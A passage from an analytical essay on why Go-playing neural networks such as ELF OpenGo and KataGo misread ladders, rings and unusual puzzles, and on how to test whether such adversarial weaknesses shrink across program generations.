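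This view doesn't explain the ladder failures well. Ladders are common in Go, so ELF OpenGo encountered plenty of them in 20 million self-play games, yet it still misread them. The view doesn't fully explain the ring failures either. Ju's residual network learned from human games rather than self-play, but it also misjudged rings. Human players seldom build them, so rare training examples could still be the cause, but then the problem isn't limited to self-play. ResTNet did much better with the same games, so network design must matter too.

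Average strength seems to carry over in part to unusual positions, though nobody can say in advance to which ones. The *Mathematical Go* puzzles are very unlike the endgames of normal play, yet the strong KataGo network did better than the weak one on every set. Without search, the strong network solved 58.2% of the original puzzles and the weak one 40.0%, a modest gain for two networks more than 6,000 Elo points apart in KataGo's self-play ratings.

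That makes the view hard to refute, because even if a program survives every known attack, a supporter can say that the next attacker will find a new one. A better test would give new attackers the same computing power against each generation of programs and record how often they succeed. If the growing-pains view is right, the success rate should fall across generations even when attackers can look for new weaknesses.
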